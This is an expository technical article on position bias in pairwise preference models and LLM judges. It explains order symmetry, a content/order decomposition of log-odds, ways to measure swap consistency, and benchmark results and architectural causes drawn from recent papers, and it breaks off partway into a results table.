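# Position bias and order symmetry in pairwise preference models

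## What does order symmetry require of a pairwise preference model?

A preference model is a machine-learning model that compares two answers (responses) to the same request (prompt) and estimates which one people would prefer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, build preference models because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Annotators compare a large set of pairs once, and the model trained on their choices then makes further comparisons in their place. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) sorts the uses by stage. Before fine-tuning, a preference model can help developers select good training examples. During reinforcement learning, it supplies the reward, the number that training pushes the language model to increase. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Once the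 language model is in service, the preference model's scores can rank several candidate answers so that the user sees only the best one.

Order symmetry requires that a pairwise preference model's judgment not depend on which response comes first. The responses have to be presented in some order, but that order carries no information about which is better. Many trained models violate order symmetry by systematically favoring the first or second position regardless of the responses' content, which researchers call position bias.

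### Scoring one response, or reading two

The older design avoids the problem altogether. A scalar reward model reads the prompt and a single response and outputs one number, the score r. To compare responses A and B, it scores each separately and passes the difference through the logistic function σ, which turns any number into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

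This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The inverse of σ is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the log-odds that A beats B are A's score minus B's. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953.

The Bradley-Terry model comes from the ranking of sports teams. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) works out what must be true of annotators for the model to describe their choices. Each response must have a fixed underlying value. Each annotator then adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases must follow a logistic distribution. For training, developers usually minimise −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the labelled pairs (*RewardUQ*, 2026). This loss falls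 as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected response's score.

A joint pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both responses in one input. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use one that returns a single number between 0 and 1. They call it a more expressive version of the scalar model, since the network processes both responses together. On calibration, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that a scalar model has to place responses to every kind of prompt on one consistent scale, while a joint model only has to judge which of two responses is better. Both arguments are plausible, but Tang and colleagues compared their joint models with language models used as classifiers rather than with scalar reward models, so their accuracy figures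 don't measure how much the second response in the input contributes.

Joint models take more compute to run. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), ranking n responses takes n scores with a scalar model and n(n − 1)/2 comparisons with a joint one. For 16 responses, that is 16 runs versus 120, or 240 if the joint model must compare every pair in both orders.

### How a joint model gives its answer

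The simplest pairwise preference model is a language model with a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a number. Developers train the model so that this number is the log-odds that the first response wins.

The second form uses the language model's existing ability to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Xu and colleagues ask whether one response is better than the other and train the model to answer yes or no. They use the difference between the model's raw outputs for the two words as the log-odds. Other models choose between two labels, such as A and B. With the yes/no wording, a language model may favour the word "yes" regardless of the responses. If the question always asks whether the first response is better, this looks exactly like a preference for the first slot.

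The third form is the generative judge, which writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. It may be an ordinary chat model given instructions or a model trained for judging. It doesn't report a probability directly. Because the reasoning varies from run to run, some developers sample several verdicts and take a vote, as Xu and colleagues note. The share of votes for one response gives a rough estimate of p. A single written verdict per order shows little more than which side of 0.5 the model was on.

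### The condition

Write p(A,B) for the probability that the first response wins when A is in the first slot and B in the second, and l(A,B) for the log-odds of that probability. Then p(B,A) is the probability that B wins when B comes first. Order symmetry requires that the two runs describe the same preference:

p(A,B) = 1 − p(B,A), or equivalently l(A,B) = −l(B,A)

This condition is called antisymmetry. The second form follows from the first because replacing p by 1 − p inverts the ratio p / (1 − p), which changes the sign of its logarithm. *RewardUQ* derives the condition from the labels. If A is the preferred response, then B is not, so swapping the pair and inverting the label gives the same example.

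A scalar reward model meets the condition whatever its weights, even before training, because it scores each response separately and the scores can't depend on the order. Its log-odds are r(A) − r(B), and exchanging the responses gives r(B) − r(A), which is the same number with the opposite sign.

A joint model has no comparable constraint. The two orders are different input texts, and the network can assign them unrelated numbers. Tang and colleagues start from a training objective that raises the average of ln p(winner, loser), with the winner always written first. A joint model can maximise this objective by outputting 1 for every input, learning only that the first slot wins. A Bradley-Terry model cannot do this, because r(A) cannot be above r(B) while r(B) is above r(A). Tang and colleagues warn that the objective can bias a model towards the first response, and they randomise the order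 during training. Some joint architectures are antisymmetric by construction, but standard language models are not.

If the two responses are identical, the condition becomes p(A,A) = 1 − p(A,A), which only 0.5 satisfies. Any other output is an order effect, so this check needs no preference labels. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, ran it on three language models acting as judges, each choosing among five verdicts scored from +2 (a strong win for the first response) to −2. Across 4,000 comparisons of a response with itself, DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 99.6%. Nemotron-3-Nano did so only 42.3% of the time, and its average score was +0.92, favouring the first response.

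An order-symmetric model must treat identical responses as tied, but a model that does so can still be biased by order. When Gondara and colleagues ran 500 comparisons through each judge in both orders, DeepSeek and Qwen favoured the response in the second position by an average of 0.33, even though they had nearly always called identical responses a tie. The bias may appear only when the responses differ, or a scale of five verdicts may be too coarse to register a small bias between identical responses.

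Antisymmetry also doesn't guarantee that a model is right, since one that always outputs 0.5 satisfies it, or that its preferences are consistent across pairs. Suppose l(A,B), l(B,C) and l(C,A) all equal 1, and each reversed order gives −1. Every pair is antisymmetric, yet the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A Bradley-Terry model can't produce this cycle because the three score gaps always add up to zero. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) replaces the score with a vector for each response and proves that such vectors can reproduce any antisymmetric table of pairwise scores, including those with cycles. Whether a model should allow cycles is a matter of taste, since human judgements contain them too.

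In practice, cycles seem uncommon. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), 89 to 98% of triples of candidate solutions had no cycles, depending on the model and the aspect judged. Random judgments would leave 75% of triples without cycles on average, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

The reverse failure is just as easy to construct. A model can give every response a score and add a bonus of 2 for the first slot, so that l(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + 2. The scores then rank all the responses without cycles, but the model violates antisymmetry on every pair.

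### The content part and the order part

In that last formula one piece changes sign when the responses swap and the other stays put. The log-odds of any joint model on any pair split the same way. Run the pair in both orders and define

c = (l(A,B) − l(B,A)) / 2, the content part

o = (l(A,B) + l(B,A)) / 2, the order part

Adding and subtracting these gives back the two outputs:

l(A,B) = c + o and l(B,A) = −c + o

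If the names A and B trade places, c changes sign and o does not. The pair is antisymmetric exactly when o = 0.

The split assumes nothing about how the model works, since it only rewrites two numbers as two others. The names "content" and "order" may therefore suggest more than the split shows. The content part includes every effect that moves with the responses when they are swapped, including any preference for long answers, and the order part includes every effect that stays with the slot, including a bias towards the word "yes".

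Gondara and colleagues arrive at the same arithmetic for their five-step verdicts, and Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) do so for log-odds in *BayesJudge*. *BayesJudge* states both log-odds for the same response A, so its second one has the opposite sign to l(B,A), and its position bias is half of o. The paper also shows that allowing ties causes no problem, because the probability of a tie cancels when one compares A with B. Its model also assumes that each judge has one position bias that applies to every pair, whereas o as defined here can differ from pair to pair.

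Both orders are needed to separate the content effect c from the order effect o, because a single run gives only c + o. A log-odds of 3 might come from c = 3 and o = 0, from c = 1 and o = 2, or from c = −1 and o = 4. In the last case, the model picks A even though it favours B on content.

The running example is the middle case, c = 1 and o = 2, in which the model mildly favours A on content and favours the first slot twice as strongly.

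| Order | Log-odds that the first slot wins | Probability for the first slot | Probability for A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 | A |
| B first | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | B |

Each response wins when it comes first. The two first-slot probabilities add up to 1.684, where antisymmetry requires 1. With the same content part and no order part, the model would give A a probability of 0.731 in either order. (That this matches the first slot's figure in the second row is a coincidence of the numbers: o − c happens to equal c.)

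### When the verdict flips

The verdict on a pair changes with the order exactly when |o| is greater than |c|. To see why, ask when the model picks A. With A first, it picks A if c + o is positive. With B first, it picks A if l(B,A) is negative, which means that c − o is positive. The model therefore picks the same response both times when c + o and c − o have the same sign, and two numbers have the same sign when their product is positive:

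(c + o)(c − o) = c² − o² > 0

This holds when |c| > |o|. If |o| > |c|, the product is negative, so the signs differ and the pair is discordant. If |c| = |o|, one of the log-odds is zero and the model is undecided in that order.

When |c| is larger than |o|, the sign of c determines the winner, which is the response the model favours on content. When |o| is larger, the same slot wins in both orders, the first if o is positive and the second if o is negative.

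The slot thus determines the winner of a discordant pair, so a single-order verdict on such a pair should be worth little. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports this for four judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark with reference answers. A single-order verdict matched the reference on 60 to 69% of the pairs that kept their verdict under a swap, and on 47 to 51% of those that changed it. The second range is close to 50% because exactly one of the two orders gives the right answer on a discordant pair, so a single order is right half the time if the better response is equally likely to be in either slot.

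The rule also suggests that narrow verdicts flip more easily than wide ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), each additional 0.1 of margin in a judge's original verdict roughly halved the odds of a flip. That estimate pools position swaps with other disturbances, such as appeals to authority or emotional wording, so it supports the rule only loosely. A verdict with a wide margin in one order can still flip, as the running example does despite log-odds of 3 with A first.

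Picking the same winner in both orders is a weaker property than antisymmetry. With c = 3 and o = 1, the model picks A in both orders, but it gives A a probability of 0.982 in the first slot and 0.881 in the second. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the winner. But Xu and colleagues use the win probability as the reward in training, and with a single order the same response would get a reward about 0.1 higher in the first slot than in the second. They run both orders and average the two probabilities.

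## How is order sensitivity measured, and how large is it?

To measure order sensitivity, an evaluator runs each pair of responses through the model in both orders. Each verdict is a position, first or second, so the evaluator then converts it to the response shown in that position.

If the evaluator also knows which response is better, each pair has one of four outcomes. The table shows them for a hypothetical model and 1,000 pairs.

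| What the model picks | Pairs | Better response first | Better response second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better response in both orders | 620 | right | right |
| The worse response in both orders | 130 | wrong | wrong |
| The first slot in both orders | 190 | right | wrong |
| The second slot in both orders | 60 | wrong | right |
| Right verdicts | | 810 | 680 |

Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the model picks the same response in both orders, here (620 + 130) / 1,000 = 75%. The other 25% are discordant, and many papers report this share as the flip rate. The model picks the first slot both times on 19% of all pairs and the second slot both times on 6%.

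Accuracy is 81% when the better response comes first and 68% when it comes second. The 13-point gap equals the difference between the two slot biases, 19 − 6, because the 620 pairs judged correctly in both orders and the 130 judged incorrectly in both add nothing to the gap.

A stricter score counts a pair only if the model judges it correctly in both orders, which here gives 62%. Averaging accuracy over the two orders gives 74.5%, because each discordant pair counts as half correct. On the stricter score, a model that always picks the first slot gets 0%, one that guesses independently in each order averages 25%, and one that picks a response at random but keeps it after the swap averages 50%.

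These quantities are tied together, so a reader can rebuild the whole table from three published figures:

right in both = (accuracy first + accuracy second − 1 + consistency) / 2

With the numbers above, (0.81 + 0.68 − 1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.62. Subtracting 0.62 from each accuracy gives the two slot biases.

Unlike accuracy, consistency and the slot biases can be measured without preference labels, because an evaluator can see that the model chose the first slot in both orders without knowing which response was better. However, the 130 pairs that the model gets wrong in both orders still raise its consistency score.

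### Why a fixed order misreports the model

A benchmark that always lists the better response first would report 81% accuracy for this model. It would rank a model that scores 78% in either order lower, even though that model is more accurate on average across the two orders. If this model favoured the second slot instead, the benchmark would understate its accuracy.

RewardBench is a widely used benchmark of response pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that its standard loader for generative judges puts every chosen response in slot A. A judge that always answered "A" would therefore score 100%.

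The layout also makes Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, uninformative. Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement with the human labels and p_e is the agreement expected from how often the judge and the humans use each label. If the human label is always "A", p_o and p_e both equal the rate at which the judge says "A", so the numerator is zero for every judge, however accurate. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order within each pair, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898 across 21 judges.

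Shuffling removes the distortion from the average but hides the order effect. On the 1,000 pairs above, a shuffled run would give an accuracy of about 74.5%, with no sign that a quarter of the verdicts depend on the order. Shuffling also adds noise, because each of the 250 discordant pairs comes out right or wrong depending on its random order. The reported accuracy therefore varies from one shuffle to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

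### Why the unit is the pair

Running 1,000 pairs in both orders produces 2,000 verdicts, but the two verdicts on each pair are not independent. They concern the same responses, so a model that gets one right will usually get the other right too.

Treating the two verdicts on each pair as independent gives the wrong error bars. It understates the standard error of the 74.5% average accuracy, giving 0.97 points instead of the 1.13 computed from each pair's average score. It overstates the standard error of the 13-point gap between the two accuracies, giving 1.93 points instead of the 1.53 from the paired calculation.

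Sometimes even the pairs are not independent. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, study where people prefer an advertisement to appear in a chatbot's answer. They write four versions of each answer and compare every version with every other, which gives six pairs per conversation. To check whether their results are stable, they split the data by conversation so that related pairs stay together.

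### Testing for a systematic slot preference

The discordant pairs also allow a simple test of whether the model favors one slot overall. If it does not, each discordant pair is equally likely to go to either slot, so the number that go to the first slot should behave like the number of heads in 250 fair coin tosses, with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of about 7.9. The observed 190 is more than eight standard deviations above the mean, and an exact binomial calculation gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ for a split at least this uneven.

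The exact calculation is most useful when there are few discordant pairs. If 16 discordant pairs split 12 to 4, the first slot wins three times as often as the second, much as in the larger sample. But 16 fair coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven 7.7% of the time, so the evidence for a slot preference is weak. Consistent pairs don't affect the test because each gives one win to each slot.

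This calculation is the exact McNemar test. The test can also compare two judges on the same items, where the informative items are those on which exactly one judge has the property in question. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) uses it this way, so its significance results concern differences between judges, not the slot preference of any one judge.

A clear result shows that one slot wins more often, but an unclear result doesn't show that order is irrelevant. A model with 125 discordant pairs on each side would show no overall preference for either slot, yet it would still reverse a quarter of its verdicts when the order is swapped. That could happen because its verdicts vary at random, or because it favours the first slot on some kinds of pair and the second on others.

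### Separating bias from random variation

A generative judge can change its verdict from run to run, so some flips after a swap would have happened without one. To account for this, evaluators can run the same order more than once and measure how often the verdict changes.

Suppose the model picks A with probability p when A comes first and with probability q when B comes first, and that the runs are independent. Then:

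disagreement between the two orders = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

disagreement between two runs of one order, averaged over both orders = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p − q)². This is the square of the order effect on that pair, and it equals the disagreement a swap causes beyond that of a plain rerun.

When p and q are both 0.6, order has no effect. The verdict still changes on 48% of swaps, but it changes just as often when the same order is rerun. In the running example from the previous section, p is 0.953 and q is 0.269, so a swap changes the verdict 71% of the time and a rerun only 24%. The difference of 47 percentage points is (p − q)², or 0.684².

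Averaged over a benchmark, the bias toward the first slot minus the bias toward the second equals the average of p − q, in which effects of opposite sign cancel. This excess is the average of (p − q)², whose terms are never negative and so can't cancel. A model that favours the first slot on half of its pairs and the second slot on the other half shows no net bias but a large excess.

Random variation therefore lowers swap consistency without creating a net slot preference, and the binomial test stays valid for a judge that samples its answers. Randomness alone cannot lower expected consistency below 50%, because when p equals q, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. A consistency well below 50% on a large sample can only come from an order effect.

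Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, reduces this variation but does not always remove it. Brocai and Becker note that the OpenAI models in their study don't support fully deterministic output, which may inflate the inconsistency they report.

### Flipping whole benchmarks

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested five judges on six benchmarks. They ran each benchmark in its published order, then with every pair flipped, then with each pair in random order.

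The largest effect came from RRM-7B, a judge that writes out its reasoning before it decides. On PPE-IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, it scored 75.8% in one fixed order and 29.6% in the other. On IFBench, a similar benchmark, it scored 74.2% and 30.2%. With random orders it scored 51.0% and 53.2% respectively, close to chance, so almost all of its apparent skill on these two benchmarks came from the order of the responses.

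The gap between the two fixed orders was much smaller for the other judges. Averaged over the six benchmarks, it was 22.1 points for RRM-7B, between 4.6 and 6.2 for two versions of RM-R1-7B, another reasoning judge, and 2.5 for Rubric-RM, which judges against a written list of criteria. It was 1.3 points for Rubric-ARM, the judge that the paper introduces. Xu, Liu and colleagues shuffled the response order when they trained Rubric-ARM.

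A small gap in this design can come from how the dataset orders responses rather than from the model. If the published order already puts the better response first half the time, flipping every pair leaves it first half the time, so even a model that always picks the first slot would score 50% before and after. The paper doesn't report how often the better response comes first.

RRM-7B's gaps of 46 and 44 points on PPE-IFEval and IFBench show that those benchmarks are unbalanced. The Qwen version of RM-R1-7B had gaps of only 4.8 and 1.4 points on them, so its net slot preference there is small. On the other four benchmarks, where RRM-7B's gaps were between 8 and 12 points, it is unclear from the table whether a small gap reflects a weak preference or a balanced layout.

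Chance also affects these scores. On FollowBench, RRM-7B scored 53.8% and 64.7% in the two fixed orders but 65.5% in the random order, although a mixture of the two should on average score between them. Differences of a point or two between judges, including the gap between Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, are too small to interpret without repeated runs.

### Correct and incorrect proofs

Measuring order sensitivity more cleanly requires pairs in which one response is certainly better and its position is known. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) provides 250 such pairs, each with a correct and a flawed proof in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer program can check. The flaws include a single altered symbol, misleading comments, and Python code where the task requires Lean. For four of the five kinds of flaw, the Lean checker confirmed that the flawed proof fails.

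Each pair was shown in both orders, and one verdict was sampled per order at a temperature of 1. The table gives the reported percentages for five models. The two slot-bias columns are calculated by subtracting the "right in both" figure from each accuracy.

| Model | Right, correct proof first | Right, correct proof second | Right in both orders | Swap consistency | First-slot bias | Second-slot bias |
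|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 25.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 51.3 | 30.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 47.0 | 22.6 | 30.3 |
| Selene-1-70B | 50.0 | 60.4 | 44.4 | 78.4 | 5.6 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 94.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 85.5 | 0.4 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write proofs, picked the proof in the first slot in both orders on about 86% of the pairs. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 52%, but a benchmark that always listed the correct proof first would have ranked it above Claude Opus 4.5. Its consistency, the share of pairs on which it picked the same proof in both orders, is 14%. Random variation alone would give at least 50%, so order clearly affects its choices.

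Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate judge in the study, also favours the first slot. Its biases imply that, of 250 pairs, it chose the first slot in both orders on about 63 and the second slot in both orders on about 25. If it had no slot preference, a split that uneven would have a probability below 0.001 under a binomial test. It is less clear how many of its flips are random, because its consistency of 64.9% is above the floor and the study did not rerun pairs in the same order.

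Most of the models favoured the first slot, but GPT-4o and Selene-1-70B, an open model trained as a judge, leaned toward the second. GPT-4o's consistency of 47% is close to what random guessing would produce, and its low accuracy in both orders suggests that it often could not tell the proofs apart.

Papers label these measures differently, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing figures. Ulusan and colleagues report swap consistency as "agreement". Their "consistency" column matches a different calculation, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders divided by the higher of the two orders' accuracies. The two measures are easy to confuse because their values can be close. The invented model at the start of this section would score 75% on swap consistency and 77% on the other measure.

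Their choice of headline score also affects their comparison of pairwise and separate scoring. They also had each model score proofs one at a time, and report that Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 70.1% of pairs that way but on only 59.8% when it saw both proofs together. They attribute the generally lower pairwise scores to the requirement that a model be right in both orders. For Claude Opus 4.5, that requirement accounts for the entire drop, because its average accuracy over the two orders is 77.4%, higher than the 70.1% from separate scoring.

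A model can have high consistency and very low accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same result in both orders on 98.4% of pairs but was never right in both. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that it consistently selects the wrong proof. Because the model had almost no correct answers in either order, it seems at least as likely that it failed to give usable verdicts and the scoring counted those failures as wrong answers, which would produce the same figures.

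### An audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues made the broadest of these measurements in March and April 2026. They tested 21 judges from nine providers at temperature zero, collecting about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. For 17 of the judges, they measured both flip rates and rerun stability, with three to five runs per item and stored answers switched off so that each run produced new ones. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons with human preference labels and 350 JudgeBench items with objectively correct answers.

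The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Judging the Judges* by Shi and colleagues (2025), for flip rates of 25% to 50%. The newer figures are lower, but they aren't a clean measure of progress because the models, prompts and benchmarks all differ.

| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Rerun reliability, MT-Bench | Reported position bias, MT-Bench |
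|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.959 | 0.047 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.888 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

Most judges flipped more often on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's flip rate tripled. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there. This fits the rule that a verdict flips only when the order part outweighs the content part, because a judge that can tell which answer is correct has a large content part even on items that other judges find hard.

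Rerun reliability is measured here by Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when every run gives the same verdicts. Qwen 3 8B has nearly perfect reliability and the highest flip rate on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox, but the two can easily occur together, since a judge that always picks the first slot gives the same verdicts on every run. Developers who check a judge only by rerunning it will miss the order effect.

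Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 have almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench (about 19% and 18%), but for different reasons. Minimax M2.7's individual runs matched the majority of its three runs 94.3% of the time. If every disagreement was two runs against one, two runs in the same order differ on about 11% of items. A similar estimate for Qwen 3 8B gives about 1%. Nearly all of Qwen's flips therefore come from the order, while more than half of Minimax's would probably have occurred without a swap.

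The last column needs more caution because the reported values for nine of the 17 judges are higher than the definition allows. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of runs in which slot A wins. In the worked example, slot A wins 1,130 of the 2,000 runs, or 56.5%, so position bias is 0.065, half the 13-point accuracy gap. The gap can't exceed the flip rate, so position bias can't exceed half the flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B, that limit would be about 0.095, but the reported value is 0.192.

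Ties are probably the explanation. MT-Bench has a tie label, and a judge that declares a tie on 20% of pairs and splits the rest evenly between the slots gives slot A a share of 40%. The formula would then give a bias of 0.10 even though the judge has no slot preference. Subtracting the second slot's share of wins from the first slot's share would avoid this problem and also show which slot the judge favors, which the absolute value hides. Qwen's flip rate and rerun reliability already establish its order sensitivity without this column.

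To keep the judges comparable, the audit also switched off or limited built-in reasoning where the provider allowed it, so its figures may not hold when the same models reason at length before answering.

### The preferred slot changes with the task

A judge that favours one slot on one task may favour the other slot on another task. Brocai and Becker had six small judges compare texts from two collections, with 200 texts from each. In CLEAR, the judge picks the passage that is easier for students to read from a pair. In ASAP 2.0, it picks the better of two student essays using a long list of criteria. They recorded which slot won in every discordant pair.

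| Judge | Flip rate, CLEAR | Flips won by first slot, CLEAR | Flip rate, ASAP | Flips won by first slot, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22% | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 97% | 27% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21% | 89% | 22% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 16% | 89% | 17% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 99% | 16% | 86% |

The slot bias of four of the six models reversed direction between the collections. GPT-5.4-mini's flips went almost entirely to the first slot on CLEAR and almost entirely to the second on ASAP, at similar overall rates. The two tasks differ in texts, questions and prompt length, so the study doesn't show which of these caused the reversal. But a slot bias measured on one task clearly can't be treated as a fixed property of the model. If the two collections were pooled, GPT-5.4-mini's opposite biases would largely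 cancel, and the binomial test might not detect them.

### Most flips happen on close pairs

Brocai and Becker also sorted the pairs by how far apart human raters had placed the two texts. On CLEAR, GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 34% of the closest quarter of pairs and 4% of the farthest quarter. All six judges showed the same pattern on both collections. According to Brocai and Becker, Shi and colleagues had already found in *Judging the Judges* that the quality gap is a key factor in position bias.

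The flip rule predicts this pattern, since the content part is near zero when two texts are about equally good. A very strong slot preference can still cause flips on pairs that are far apart. On CLEAR, Gemma-3-4B flipped on 54% of the farthest quarter of pairs, compared with 91% of the closest quarter.

Flips on close pairs also do less damage to a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two texts whose scores differ by 0.1 win with probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, so the two verdicts are almost equally likely. When the scores differ by 3, the weaker text wins less than 5% of the time, so a wrong verdict pulls the estimated scores strongly in the wrong direction.

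To isolate this effect, Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that erred mainly on distant pairs recovered the human ranking much less well than judges that erred mainly on close ones, a difference that overall agreement does not measure.

Real judges show the same pattern. Gemma-3-4B had a swap consistency of only 22% on CLEAR, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. After both orders were combined, their rankings correlated with the human ranking almost equally well, at 0.676 and 0.691 respectively. A discordant pair counts as a tie in the combined result, and Gemma's verdicts on distant pairs were enough to order most of the texts.

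Brocai and Becker correlated several measures with the quality of the final ranking across the 12 combinations of judge and collection. Consistency on the farthest quarter of pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking quality, compared with 0.25 for consistency on the closest quarter. The correlation for overall consistency was 0.56, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The share of flips won by the first slot was almost unrelated to ranking quality, with a correlation of 0.13.

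Brocai and Becker reasonably conclude that overall consistency is a poor guide for choosing a judge, but 12 data points from six small models can't establish that it is uninformative. A correlation of 0.56 is moderate, and they acknowledge that their test had little power to detect one. The contrast between distant and close pairs is better supported. Measuring it requires a trusted ranking of the items, which many benchmarks lack because they consist of isolated pairs labelled only with a winner.

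Allowing the judge to declare a tie helps to show which flips reflect indecision. Without that option, a judge that sees no difference must still name a winner, and position can determine which answer it picks. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal how often an evaluator is indifferent. For example, a 60 to 40 split between A and B could come from an evaluator who always has a preference, or from one who sees a tie 50% of the time, prefers A 30% of the time and prefers B 20% of the time.

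*LLMAdBench* counts a swap error unless a verdict for the first response becomes a verdict for the second after the swap, or a tie remains a tie. The two responses in each pair deliberately differ only in where the same advertisement appears in the same answer. Ai and colleagues tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even the most stable had a swap error rate of about one quarter. In the 21-judge audit, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on fewer than 4% of MT-Bench pairs. A low flip rate on ordinary benchmark pairs therefore doesn't guarantee stable verdicts between near-identical responses.

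## Why does a trained model depend on the order?

An order effect can come from how a language model processes a sequence, from the loss used to train it as a judge, or from preferences it had before that training. Swapping the responses shows how large the effect is but not where it comes from. To find a cause, researchers have to change one of these factors and see whether the effect changes.

### The input is a sequence

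Language models are transformers, networks that pass an input's tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's internal representation with a weighted average of token representations. Most language models apply a causal mask, which limits that average to the token itself and the tokens before it. They also use position encodings, which give the model each token's place in the sequence. In the common rotary form (RoPE), the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

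The causal mask and the position encodings both treat the two slots differently. Under a causal mask, the network can use the first response when it processes the second, but not the other way around. The position encodings also put the second response closer to the verdict. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes the consequence for models that rank a list of candidates, where a candidate's score depends on its position and on every candidate before it, as well as on the shared context and its own text.

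A causal mask can favour early text regardless of its content. Suppose an input has four tokens (the prompt, the first response, the second response and the verdict), and each token attends equally to itself and to every token before it. After one layer, the verdict draws 25% of its content from each token. After two layers, 27% comes from the first response and 15% from the second. After three, the shares are 20% and 6%, and most of the rest comes from the prompt. The first response has the larger share because the second response's representation already contains part of it, so attending to the second response also brings in some of the first.

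Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove more generally that the first token's share of every later token's content approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. The share of the token in position j after t layers is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens partly offset this effect.

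The proof covers a simplified network without residual connections, which carry each token's own representation forward from layer to layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include these connections and find that influence doesn't have to concentrate on the first token. At finite depth, influence often follows a U shape, with the beginning and end of the input counting for more than the middle. In a judge's prompt, the first response is nearer the beginning and the second is nearer the end, so this theory doesn't predict which position the judge will favor.

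Greater influence on the verdict also isn't the same as a preference. Suppose a model estimates the quality of each response, s(A) and s(B), with positive values for good responses and negative values for bad ones. It then gives the first slot a weight w₁ and the second a weight w₂:

l(A,B) = w₁s(A) − w₂s(B)

Running both orders gives these two parts:

c = (w₁ + w₂)(s(A) − s(B)) / 2

o = (w₁ − w₂)(s(A) + s(B)) / 2

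With weights of 1.2 and 0.8 and qualities of 2 and 1, the order part is 0.6, which favours the first slot. With qualities of −1 and −2, the content part is the same but the order part is −0.6, which favours the second slot. Extra attention to the first response magnifies its flaws as well as its strengths. This could explain why GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first slot on one collection of texts and the second slot on another, though no result from that study tests this explanation.

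### Removing the mask and the position encodings

An experiment is needed to confirm that the architecture produces the order effect that is possible in theory. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, removed the causal mask, the position encodings or both from Gemma 2B, a small open model. They fine-tuned each version on multiple-choice questions and tested it with the options in different orders. The table gives each version's average accuracy over the orders and the share of questions it answered correctly in every order, both in percent.

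| Causal mask | Position encodings | PIQA, average | PIQA, right in every order | ARC-Challenge, average | ARC-Challenge, right in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
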